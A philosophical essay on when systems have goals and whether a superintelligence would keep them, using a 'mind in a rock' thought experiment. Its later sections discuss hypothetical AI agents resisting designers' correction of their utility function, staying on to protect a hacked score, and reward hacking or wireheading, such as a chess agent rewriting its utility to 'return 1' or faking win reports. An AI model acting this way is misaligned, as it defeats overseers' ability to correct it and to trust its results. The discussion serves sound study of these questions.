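Three informal cases from Dennett illustrate when an object is better described as having a goal. One could say a falling stone "wants to reach the ground", but that doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as an agent. The network that suggests its moves is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

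The weights in the calculation favor simplicity. In the most general version, a device that takes n bits to describe starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and goals can be weighted the same way. A trivial utility function, which spells out every move in advance, then has no advantage over a list of the moves, because it is just as long.

Orseau and colleagues tried a smaller version in a simulated grid, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. That still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules, including one for following walls. An agent has just four possible goals, one for each balloon. They found that some of the triangle's paths were better explained by treating it as a device, and others by treating it as an agent.

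The answer depends on the starting weights, hence the word "relative" in the paper's subtitle. One refinement penalizes device descriptions for the computing time they use but lets agents plan without penalty. The paper notes that everything might then look like an agent, and suggests a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. I don't think this dependence on the weights defeats the definition, but it means a borderline verdict reflects the weights as much as the object.

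If an object has only one possible output, observing it can't change the probabilities in Bayes' rule. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that the lectern will stay where it is, so the probability remains at the one half assumed at the start, however long anyone watches.

### Scoring a thermostat and a rock

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

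1. Choose the decisions to look at and a utility function over the outcomes they affect.
2. For each level of success that is possible, work out the behaviour that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. This gives a range of models, from clumsy pursuers of the goal to perfect ones.
3. Find the model that best predicts what the system actually does, and take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the action taken.
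4. Subtract the same average for a uniformly random guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Now take a thermostat that can switch the heating on or off, and suppose it makes the right choice 95% of the time, whether the room is too cold or too warm. The best model also chooses correctly with a probability of 95%. Its average log probability is

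0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 = −0.1985

A random guess between two actions has a log probability of ln(1/2) = −0.6931. The score is therefore −0.1985 + 0.6931, or about 0.49 nats per decision. On average, each decision multiplies the evidence for the goal over pure chance by about 1.64, so 20 decisions favour the goal by a factor of about 20,000.

A rock has one available action, which is to stay where it is. The goal model and a random guess both give that action a probability of 1, so the score is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0 for any goal, including R and D.

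The score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for any outcome the system can't influence. It also doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which makes the wrong choice 95% of the time, also scores 0.49, because being wrong that often is no more likely to happen by chance than being right that often.

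If an outcome could be the system's own action, the trivial utility function would be allowed again, because any deterministic system scores the maximum for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The outcome should therefore be something other than the system's actions, such as the temperature of the room rather than the position of the thermostat's switch.

MacDermott and colleagues also ran small experiments in a 4-by-10 grid, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, the score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for this larger goal fell, because more ways of behaving would reach it by luck. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as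 if only those were its goal. An observer relying on the best-fitting goal would have inferred a narrower goal than the agent had.

An object can have a goal and still score low. If the mind in the rock had no cable or robot arm, it would score zero for every outcome in the outside world, as an ordinary stone would, even if it were filling its memory with digits. Telling the two rocks apart would require measuring what happens inside them.

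### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be an objective measure. One of their examples is a "Cheese-Craving Stone" that replaces the mouse in the grid. It can't move, so its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are identical. They accept that the zero-influence result may already deal with the stone. A harder case is a mouse near a black hole, which can choose its direction, but every direction leads into the black hole. Whether the mouse counts as influencing the outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

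One difficulty is that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to pursue it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that tries to separate goals from ability by first measuring what a system can do in controlled tests, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could have managed.

They raise a more awkward problem about how specific a goal is. It's unclear whether the mouse wants this particular cheese, any cheese (even buffalo cheese), or just relief from hunger. The same problem comes up with goals D and T. Minds with these two goals might print exactly the same output up to the trillionth digit, so watching the output until then wouldn't reveal which mind was in the rock.

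So observation can leave it open *which* goal a system has. I don't think this weakens the distinction between the thermostat and the stone much. When the weather changes, the thermostat changes what it does in a way that keeps the room near 20 degrees, while the stone does nothing similar under any plausible description of the problem. For D and T, it would help to read the program and check whether it contains a stopping rule. MacDermott and colleagues agree that looking inside a system could have advantages, but they say the methods for doing this with neural networks are still at an early stage.

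Philosophers also disagree about what a successful goal description proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps even indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads Dennett's stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett's text fits the first reading better, since he says that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. But both papers agree that the description works, which is all we need to forecast what the mind in the rock will do.

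### Yudkowsky and Wolfram on "wanting"

Wolfram debated a version of this question in 2024 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They talked for about four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The contents list in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blog post about the episode, includes debates on anthropomorphism and on explaining AI behaviour by what it is for (teleologically) versus by what produces it (mechanistically).

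Wolfram asked what it could mean for a machine to "want" something, and whether the word just projects human psychology onto a mechanism. Yudkowsky was concerned with what a capable system steers the world towards, and the danger he described doesn't require the system to feel anything like human desire. Wolfram eventually took up the question in those more abstract terms, asking whether a goal picked from the whole space of possible goals would usually be deadly for people. He doubted it, but by the end he conceded that he could be convinced.

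Wolfram is right that a complete account of a system's mechanism includes everything that causes its behaviour. A thermostat has no extra ingredient called wanting. But his own idea of computational irreducibility makes goals harder to do without. It holds that the only way to find out what many systems will do is to follow every step. Someone playing against a strong chess program is in roughly that position. They can't work out its next move, but they can be fairly sure they will lose, and they can explain why by saying that the program steers towards winning.

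### The rock and the program in it

An ordinary rock does not want to remain a rock. It resists a hammer to some extent because chemical bonds hold it together, and assuming that it also wants to stay intact does not improve predictions of what the hammer will do to it.

The mind in the rock is made of the same atoms, but its program makes it an agent. Its goal is whatever its choices steer towards, unless some philosophers are right that only living things can have goals of their own. Goal R, like D or T, would have to come from the program. Being made of granite wouldn't give the mind that goal, just as running on silicon doesn't give a chess program a goal about silicon.

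A mind that runs on a rock might defend its rock only because it needs the rock to compute, so this would be weak evidence that it cares about the rock itself. To test this, someone could offer the mind a faster computer on the condition that the rock be crushed.

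## Whether goals depend on material and body

Suppose someone copies the mind out of the rock and into an ordinary computer. If substrate independence holds for goals, the copy has the same goal as the original. The argument for it has three steps:

1. A goal is a role in producing behaviour. To have goal D is to contain something that ranks outcomes by how many digits of pi they yield and steers choices towards the higher-ranked ones.
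2. Different materials can fill the same role.
3. So a goal can move from one material to another without changing.

Step 1 is functionalism applied to goals. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) traces functionalism to Putnam, who introduced it in 1967 as an account of pain and much later used the example of a rock to argue against it. Functionalism about goals is a weaker claim, because it leaves open whether the system feels anything.

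### A chess program on two machines

A chess program, to take a simple case, can move from a laptop to a server and still rank positions that lead to checkmate above others. Kleiner explains that every processor has an instruction set, which specifies the basic operations it can carry out, and that programs are defined relative to this set. Chips of very different size, design and speed can share an instruction set and so run the same program. If the server's instruction set differs from the laptop's, a compiler can translate the program.

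The program may not play the same moves on a faster machine, though. With ten seconds per move, it looks further ahead and will sometimes choose differently. A person who plays better after a good night's sleep still wants to win, too. So the role in step 1 has to be what the program steers towards, not the exact moves it makes.

Step 2 is only the claim that some different materials can fill the role. A bucket of water, for example, won't run a chess program. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, holds that digital, analogue and quantum computing have the same power in principle, but that some problems are far easier with one than with another. Step 3 therefore needs a qualification, because a goal can move only to material that someone can arrange in the right way, and that may be hopeless in practice for some materials.

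### Goals D and R

D passes the test about as easily as chess does, because nothing in it refers to stone and the digits of pi are the same in granite or silicon.

R, the goal of keeping this very rock as it is, can also move to a computer, even though it seems to belong to the rock. A goal can be about one object and be carried by another. For example, a museum guard's wish to protect a marble statue is in the guard's brain, not in the marble.

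Whether a copy of the program keeps the same goal depends on how the program identifies "this very rock". If it identifies the rock by its location, shape and history, the copy in the computer will guard the rock. But if its instruction is "keep the thing I am running on as it is", the copy will guard the computer, even though its program is exactly the same. Similarly, two people who both think "I want to keep my job" want to keep different jobs. For goals like this, copying the program perfectly changes the goal, and step 3 fails unless someone rewrites the program so that it still refers to the original object.

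### Goals from the needs of a living body

Enactivists hold that thinking arises from an organism's dealings with its surroundings, and some of them trace goals to the same source. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, set out a related idea. People often picture the body as a device that fuels and houses the mind, so that a vat or a robot could replace it. On the embodied view, the mind is there to serve a body that has to keep itself alive. Natural selection made some conditions attractive to organisms and others repulsive, and in the paper's phrase, "death grounds meaning". (Michael Timothy Bennett, its first author, is a computer scientist, and not the Jonathan Bennett who criticised Dennett or the Charles Bennett who worked on reversible computing.)

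Francis Heylighen gives a fuller version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Non-living things do nothing to stay as they are. A ball doesn't come back after a push, and a river that dries up doesn't look for more water. A thirsty animal does, and a plant sends its roots deeper.
2. Living things differ because they constantly make their own parts, from proteins to organs. The term for this is autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production". If it stops, the organism dies.
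3. The process is precarious, a point for which Heylighen cites Beer and Di Paolo among others. A disturbance or a lack of food can easily end it, so some things are good for the organism and others are bad. That difference is the origin of value.
4. Evolution added internal stand-ins for natural selection, which Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Even a cell membrane, which lets in food and keeps out toxins, is a simple case.
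5. AI has nothing like this. If the power failed, it would just stop. The staff and equipment of the data centre keep the electricity flowing, and the supply plays no part in the AI's decisions.

Heylighen concludes that AI has "acquired preferences rather than inherent values". He doesn't think a robot body would change that, since a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery.

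However, he defines values as systematic preferences, and a mind with goal D has those. His distinction concerns where the preferences came from and what sustains them, but a preference can be real even if it came from someone else, as when a person learns to love opera from a friend.

His argument doesn't tie goals to biological material either. He says he doesn't mean to restrict subjective experience to biological organisms, and he expects computer simulations of self-producing networks to shed light on how goal-directed systems emerge. If self-production in another material would be enough, then goals depend on organisation rather than material. This is the same argument as step 1, but with a more demanding role.

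The fifth point fits a system that answers a question and then sits idle, but is a poor fit for the mind in the rock. If a mind with goal D can foresee overheating and knows that this would end its calculation, it has a reason to cool itself, even though it doesn't make its own parts.

### Too many possibilities

Heylighen also has an argument that doesn't depend on metabolism. An agent in the real world faces far more possibilities than it could examine. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to decide what to ignore. Animals have many overlapping values that serve this purpose. An agent that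 judged everything by one rigid goal would have no such filter, and he doubts it could function in an open-ended world at all.

There are too many possibilities to search exhaustively, but pursuing a single goal doesn't require that. AlphaGo's only goal is to win at Go. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes how it searches through possible sequences of moves while neural networks estimate how likely each sequence is to win. The networks run on chips and serve one goal, yet their estimates do the filtering that Heylighen assigns to values.

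AlphaGo shows that a sense of what is relevant can come from training, without a body that has to stay alive. But Go is much more orderly than the outside world, so AlphaGo doesn't show that a single-minded agent could cope with all the possible obstacles Heylighen lists, such as hurricanes, termites and nesting birds.

### Bennett's computational dualism

Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, accuses AI researchers of making the same mistake, with software as the mind and hardware as the body. He calls this computational dualism. His argument uses three symbols, which his 2025 paper defines most clearly:

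- f₁ is the software.
- f₂ is the hardware that interprets the software. It turns a program into behaviour.
- f₃ is the environment, including any people who judge the result. It turns behaviour into success (1) or failure (0).

Whether the system succeeds is then

f₃(f₂(f₁))

Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the answer, so Bennett thinks it is pointless to make claims about success from f₁ alone.

The thermostat with crossed wires illustrates this. Let f₁ be the rule "if the reading is below 20, switch the output on". With normal wiring, the output turns on the heater and the room stays near 20 degrees. With crossed wires, the same rule turns the heater off in a cold room and on in a warm one. Someone who read only the rule would expect the opposite of what the miswired system does. Bennett and colleagues say the same about machine code, the lowest level of software. Each word is a mechanical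 trigger that means only what the designers built the hardware to do in response.

The formal basis is a result about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers the programs that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. A program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for a system that only predicts, because switching machines changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. It matters more for a system that also acts, since a bad initial assumption can keep the system from ever trying the action that would expose the error. As Bennett reports, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on measuring intelligence with the same machine that AIXI uses.

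Bennett proposes to study f₂(f₃(f₁)) instead. Here f₂ stands for the laws of nature, which the environment runs on, and the mind is part of the environment. He no longer separates software from hardware. He defines a body as a finite set of differences in the world that it can express, and a task as a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct. In the later paper he concludes that "One's body implies a set of goals and subgoals."

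This view has some merit, because a body that can't detect a difference can't act on it. If a computer with goal R had no sensor that could tell the rock from a replica, a thief could swap them and the computer would guard the replica instead.

But Bennett's own notation shows how a goal could move. Call the new hardware g₂. He is right that g₂(f₁), the old program on the new machine, may behave quite differently. So the person moving the mind should look for a translated program, g₁, such that

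g₂(g₁) = f₂(f₁)

Both machines then behave the same way, and because f₃ takes only behaviour as its input, either both succeed or both fail. Emulators do roughly this when they let a new computer run games written for an old console. Bennett's argument refutes the idea that the same code always means the same goal, but step 3 doesn't depend on that idea.

Step 3 also doesn't require an exact match. A machine that produces the digits of pi more slowly than the old one still pursues D. But if the new hardware has too little memory or lacks suitable sensors, there may be no adequate translation, in which case the move fails.

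Bennett would resist this reply, because he treats a system's purpose as what it does. On that view, almost any change of body changes the purpose. As with the trivial utility function, if a stray particle flipped a bit and the mind with goal D got the fortieth digit wrong, the error would be part of its purpose.

Brock also objects to dualism but ends up closer to the independence view. He points out that all intelligence has some physical form, including a calculation on a chip, so calling one kind "embodied" doesn't distinguish it from any other. In his account, the body contributes more computation. The retina processes an image before the brain receives it, and the springiness of a robot's limbs can do work that its control software would otherwise have to do.

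Anyone moving a mind would therefore have to find every part that helps fill the role. Human hunger depends on hormones that track the body's energy reserves, and a copy of the brain alone might omit part of this system. A mind built to calculate pi probably has fewer such parts.

### Skills that die with the hardware

Manufacturers try to make every digital chip of a given model behave identically, so that the same program will run on all of them. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described an alternative in which a system could learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, such as unknown variations in how its parts connect. Its learned settings would then be useful only on that device, "so the computation they perform is mortal: it dies with the hardware", as Hinton wrote in a passage that Kleiner quotes.

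Suppose a device multiplies its input by a stored number, and a flaw then multiplies the result by 1.1. The device learns to store 2, so an input of 1 gives 2.2. If the 2 is copied to a second device whose flaw multiplies by 0.9, the same input gives 1.8. The second device would have to store about 2.44 to match the first. This correction is easy to calculate for one part, but not for billions of parts whose flaws nobody has measured.

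*Mortal Computation* (2023) compares the failure of such a device to the death of an organism, whose knowledge, behaviour and quirks are lost with it, and argues that general AI may need to compute this way. A mind in a rock could well be mortal in this sense, because no two rocks have the same grains and cracks, and the mind would have to adapt to those in its own rock to make the most of it.

How serious this is depends on which of two readings of mortal computation, distinguished by Kleiner, is correct. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outsider fully knows. Someone could then in principle measure the device, or train a second one to give the same outputs, as engineers already train one neural network to match another. On the second, a mortal computation goes beyond anything a Turing machine can do. A digital copy could then never be exact, though another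 analogue device might still work.

Kleiner uses the idea to argue that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. A program consists of basic operations from an instruction set, so anything that runs it must be able to perform those operations. Some conscious animals can't perform them. If pain were a program, these animals couldn't feel pain, but they do, so pain isn't a program.

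The same reasoning doesn't show that goals aren't programs, even though such animals plainly have goals, because it counts two systems as doing the same thing only if they share the same basic operations. That standard is too strict for goals. A clockwork clock and a phone both keep time, although the clock can't execute any of the phone's instructions. Even for consciousness, Kleiner leaves open whether ordinary programs could realise a mortal computation.

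Bennett goes further than Hinton and says that immortal computations have never existed, because software is only a configuration of hardware. But Hinton used "immortal" to mean only that a program can run again after its hardware fails, as when someone restores a backup onto a new disk. This is possible even though a program always runs in some particular piece of matter.

Hinton's point is mainly about learned skills. Goal D can be stated in one sentence, so a failing rock could send it down its cable even if its best tricks for calculating pi were lost. But if a system learned its goals along with its skills and stores both in the same settings, as human brains presumably do, the goals are as hard to save as the skills.

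### Wolfram on where goals come from

In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) says, "An AI on its own does not have a goal." He thinks brains and clouds perform equally sophisticated computations, so people must be set apart by the details of their biology, psychology and cultural history rather than their intelligence. He thinks their goals come from those details, and he doesn't believe purpose exists in the abstract.

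Part of Wolfram's evidence is that it is hard to recognise a purpose without knowing the history. Pulsars' regular radio pulses come from rotating neutron stars, but when astronomers discovered them in the late 1960s, the pulses raised the question of whether somebody had built a beacon. One test of purpose Wolfram considers is whether a thing achieves its supposed purpose in the simplest possible way, but nearly all existing technology fails it. A computer chip, for example, has many features that exist only because of how engineering happened to develop.

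He also says that purposes change with circumstances. A thousand years ago, walking on a treadmill for an hour would have seemed crazy. Many current purposes exist because people have limited time, and he expects immortality to change them more than anything else would. This is his most direct challenge to step 3, because a person who moved into a durable machine might keep every memory but lose interest in getting things done. Much of that change would be in instrumental goals, though. People hurry because they will die, but they usually want the finished book or house for some other reason.

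Wolfram allows that "We might have given it a goal when we built the machine," so a machine can have a goal if somebody gave it one. But that history probably stops mattering once the machine is built. If engineers arranged the atoms in a kilogram of rock to pursue D, and by extraordinary luck a lava flow arranged another kilogram identically, only the first would have a purpose on Wolfram's view. Yet both would calculate the same digits and push away the same hammer, so a mind's present arrangement is enough to predict what it will do.

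### Beds, silicon and imposed ends

Like Wolfram, Fourie thinks that an AI's goals come from outside it (*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, 2025). He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and nothing in wood tends towards being slept on. On his view, an AI system likewise gets its ends from design, training and deployment, and these ends "do not arise from the nature of silicon or algorithms".

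This supports the independence view, perhaps more than Fourie intends. If silicon never supplied the goal, replacing the silicon needn't remove it.

The material still matters in another way. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if a given end can't be achieved without it, as a house can't be built without bricks and beams. Fourie applies this to AI, arguing that if a system is given a long-term end where resources are scarce, acquiring them may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. This explains instrumental convergence in Aristotelian terms, without requiring the drive to survive that Heylighen thinks AI lacks.

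Hypothetical necessity also explains what changes when a mind moves to a different material. On a chip, goal D requires electricity and perhaps a fan. In a one-kilogram rock kept at 300 kelvin in deep space, it requires keeping waste heat below about 11 watts. The final goal is the same, but many of the instrumental goals are new. An observer who saw the mind stop guarding its power cable and start checking for cracks might wrongly conclude that its final goal had changed.

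Fourie's distinction between natural things and artefacts is less secure. Border collies grow and feed themselves like other animals, but people bred them to herd sheep. His account of layers is more useful. The people who train a system, the company that deploys it and the person using it may each give it a different goal, and these goals can conflict. Copying the trained model without the company's instructions might transfer only some of the system's goals.

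### Acquiring, keeping and understanding a goal

The claim that minds need bodies can mean that an agent needs a body to acquire goals, to keep them, or to understand them. The four objections don't all support the same meaning.

| Objection | Acquiring | Keeping | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactivism | Supports it for inherent values, not for acquired ones | Suggests that acquired values are less stable | Supports a need for sensors and movement |
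| Computational dualism | Says that a body implies some goals | Shows that untranslated code may not keep them | Shows that code has no meaning without an interpreter |
| Mortal computation | Doesn't bear on it | Supports it for goals stored with learned skills | Doesn't bear on it |
| Goals from history | Supports a need for a history, not a body | Shows that some goals change with circumstances | Doesn't bear on it |

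Enactivists and Wolfram are probably right that goals first came from living creatures. Every goal that people have given to a machine so far traces back to them. But books also trace back to living creatures without being alive, so this origin doesn't show that something must be alive to have goals.

A body seems most useful for understanding. Dictionaries define words with other words, and the symbol grounding problem is the question of how any of those words comes to refer to things in the world. Heylighen accepts that sensors and limbs could in principle solve it without a metabolism. How much grounding an agent needs depends on its goal. D requires very little, because a mind can check digits of pi without ever having seen anything, while R requires some way to pick out one particular rock.

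A goal such as making people happy needs much more. Heylighen recounts Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that judges happiness by counting smiling faces, and so fills the universe with tiny smileys. That machine fails because it never had the goal its makers intended, not because it lost that goal by changing material. A living body might help it understand what happiness is, but living bodies also rely on imperfect signs. An animal that trusts a sweet taste will sometimes eat a poisonous fruit.

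Heylighen claims that a network of bodily mechanisms holds biological values in place, so they persist in a way that an AI's acquired preferences do not. The mind in the rock has no such network, so its goal will last only if something else protects it, and the obvious candidate is the mind itself.

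## Whether a superintelligence would keep its goals

Suppose someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi wants people to live, and he can see that he might well kill someone after taking the pill, so he refuses. By the same reasoning, a mind with goal D would refuse a change to its program that made it lose interest in pi, because it would then produce fewer digits.

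### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom states the argument for goal preservation very briefly. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends partly on the future.
2. It compares its options by how well each one would serve that goal.
3. What it does later will affect how well the goal turns out.
4. Its later self will act on whatever goal it has then, and a self with a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
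5. So by the standard of the present goal, letting the goal change usually has worse expected results than keeping it.
6. The agent will therefore avoid changes to its final goals unless something outweighs the loss.

This covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more.

Steps 3 and 4 don't always hold. Once a mind with goal T is sure that it has its trillion digits, nothing it does later affects T, so it has no reason to object to a new goal. And a mind with goal D could, without any loss, switch to calculating the circumference of a circle whose diameter is 1, because it would produce exactly the same digits.

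Bostrom adds that an agent can lose more by storing a goal than by deleting it. Suppose D came with an extra clause about what to do if a visitor asks for the digits of another number. Storing the clause takes up space for 1,000 digits of pi, the chance of such a visitor is one in a million, and mishandling the visit would be as bad as losing a million digits. Deleting the clause then means an expected loss of one digit but frees space for 1,000, so the mind should delete it. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate, and would then change them on purpose.

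Most of the dispute is about step 2, which assumes that the agent judges its whole future by the goal it has now.

### Present goals and later goals

A hypothetical agent makes 10 paperclips a day and has 10 days left to run. It can keep its goal of making paperclips, or it can switch at the end of the first day to a goal that scores 1,000 points for each day the agent exists. If it switches, it will make no more paperclips.

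If the agent scores every day by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 10 × 10 = 100, and switching is worth only 10, from the paperclips made on the first day. If it instead scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping is still worth 100, but switching is worth 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010.

Greater intelligence wouldn't determine which of these sums the agent uses, because both rest on the same correct predictions about what will happen. The second sum also adds paperclips to points for existing, and nothing outside the agent fixes an exchange rate between them. The agent could just as easily have chosen a goal that scores a million points a day.

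Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn this choice into a mathematical model. At each step, the agent picks an action in the world and also picks the utility function it will have next. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, which removes the temptation to invent bigger and bigger scores. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Leaving out the uncertainty, an agent that judges by its present utility function adds up

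u_now(step 1) + γ × u_now(step 2) + γ² × u_now(step 3) + …

An agent that judges by its later ones adds up

u_later(step 1) + γ × u_later(step 2) + γ² × u_later(step 3) + …

where "u_later" stands for whichever function the agent will have after that step.

The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine is likely to have. Everitt and colleagues chose this because if an agent with unlimited freedom to rewrite its goal leaves the goal alone, an agent with less freedom will too.

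### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

A *hedonistic* agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, judges the future by the utility functions it will have later. They prove that adopting a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for such an agent. With a discount factor of γ, its total utility is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No total can be higher, because no step can score more than 1.

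Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1" by typing a command. From then on it has a perfect score however badly it plays, and only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, the agent's only goal is to survive and keep that score, and it might be hard to stop. In milder cases, the agent is indifferent to being shut down.

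An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour. In the paperclip example, it would expect to go on making 10 paperclips a day even after the switch, so switching and not switching would look equally good. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent assigns to its plans, so whether it changes itself is more or less accidental. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would take no special care to avoid the rock.

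A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts correctly how it will behave after a change.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 9,010 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new version of itself that would respond badly to some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so the new version has a lower expected utility than one that responds well, and an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later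 step.

The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that leads to the same choices. Everitt and colleagues show that *all* of a realistic agent's best plans are essentially free of harmful changes. This is stronger than Bill Hibbard's 2012 result, which showed only that at least one of the agent's best plans involves no self-modification. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because they are indifferent to self-modification.

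They describe it as nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original utility function, since that is what such agents maximise. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying what goal preservation requires. The agent has to foresee the consequences of changing itself and judge them by its present goal. A superintelligence would probably meet the first condition, because it would be very good at prediction. The second depends on how its mind works, and even an extremely intelligent agent could fail to meet it.

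The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but a real agent would also have to take risks with its goal. Suppose the paperclip agent could install an upgrade after the first day that doubles its output but has a probability p of destroying its goal. It would make 10 + 9 × 20 = 190 paperclips if the upgrade worked and 10 if it failed, so the expected number is 190 − 180p. This is more than the 100 it would make without the upgrade whenever p is below one half. The agent should therefore accept even a 49% risk of losing its goal, because it values keeping the goal only for the paperclips that result. Ten upgrades with a 10% risk each would leave the original goal intact only about 35% of the time. A careful agent would first test each upgrade on a copy of itself, if it could.

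A realistic agent also has drawbacks for its designers. If they give it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct that function. If they design its utility function to change as it learns what people want, it will prefer to stop learning and keep the function it has. It may also switch off any built-in tendency to try new things at random, because random trials usually lower its expected utility, though it may need them to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

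### Reward hacking

Many AI systems learn from a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The chess agent that replaces its utility function with "return 1" is an example.

A superintelligence could also leave its utility function alone and tamper with the information that function receives, for instance by altering the chessboard program so that it always reports a win. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and don't count it as self-modification. They stress that their theorem doesn't rule it out, and cite a 2011 model of it by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau.

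The mind in the rock could do either. Suppose it measures its progress on D by reading a counter. If it is hedonistic, it may rewrite the rule that turns the counter's reading into a score. If it is realistic and its goal has always been a high reading on the counter, not the digits its designers wanted, it will keep that goal and set the counter to the largest number that fits. If its goal is the digits themselves, it will leave the counter alone, because a false reading adds no digits and might make the mind stop too soon.

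The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has proposed that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. He calls this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. If he were right about all superintelligences, the mind in the rock would soon lose interest in pi, whatever its designers intended.

Despite its name, Bach's prediction is a conjecture, and it is plausible only for some agents. Most parents would refuse a drug that gave them a lifelong false belief that their child is safe, because they want the child to be safe and the drug would do nothing for the child. A more intelligent parent might be better at making the drug but would have no more reason to take it. The prediction fits a mind that wants a high reward number, or one that judges its future by whatever goal it will have then. A realistic mind that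 wants digits would find the hack just as easily but have no reason to use it.

Reward-based training doesn't determine which of these minds it will produce. A system rewarded for each new digit might come to want either the digits or the reward. It would behave the same in both cases until it found a way to get the digits without the reward, or the reward without the digits.

### The timing problem

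Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent that could reason its way to better ends might change its goals, but Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. On his account, a mind that cares only about digits of pi would keep that goal just because it is good at matching means to ends.

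In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she refuses a friend's offer of cake. She no longer has the goal when she refuses, and there was no cake to eat on Monday when she still had it. She is never means-irrational, because she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

A superintelligence might still keep its goals, and doing so would be sensible, since keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is only that dropping a goal wouldn't be a mistake in reasoning, so knowing that a mind reasons well isn't enough to predict that it will keep its goals.

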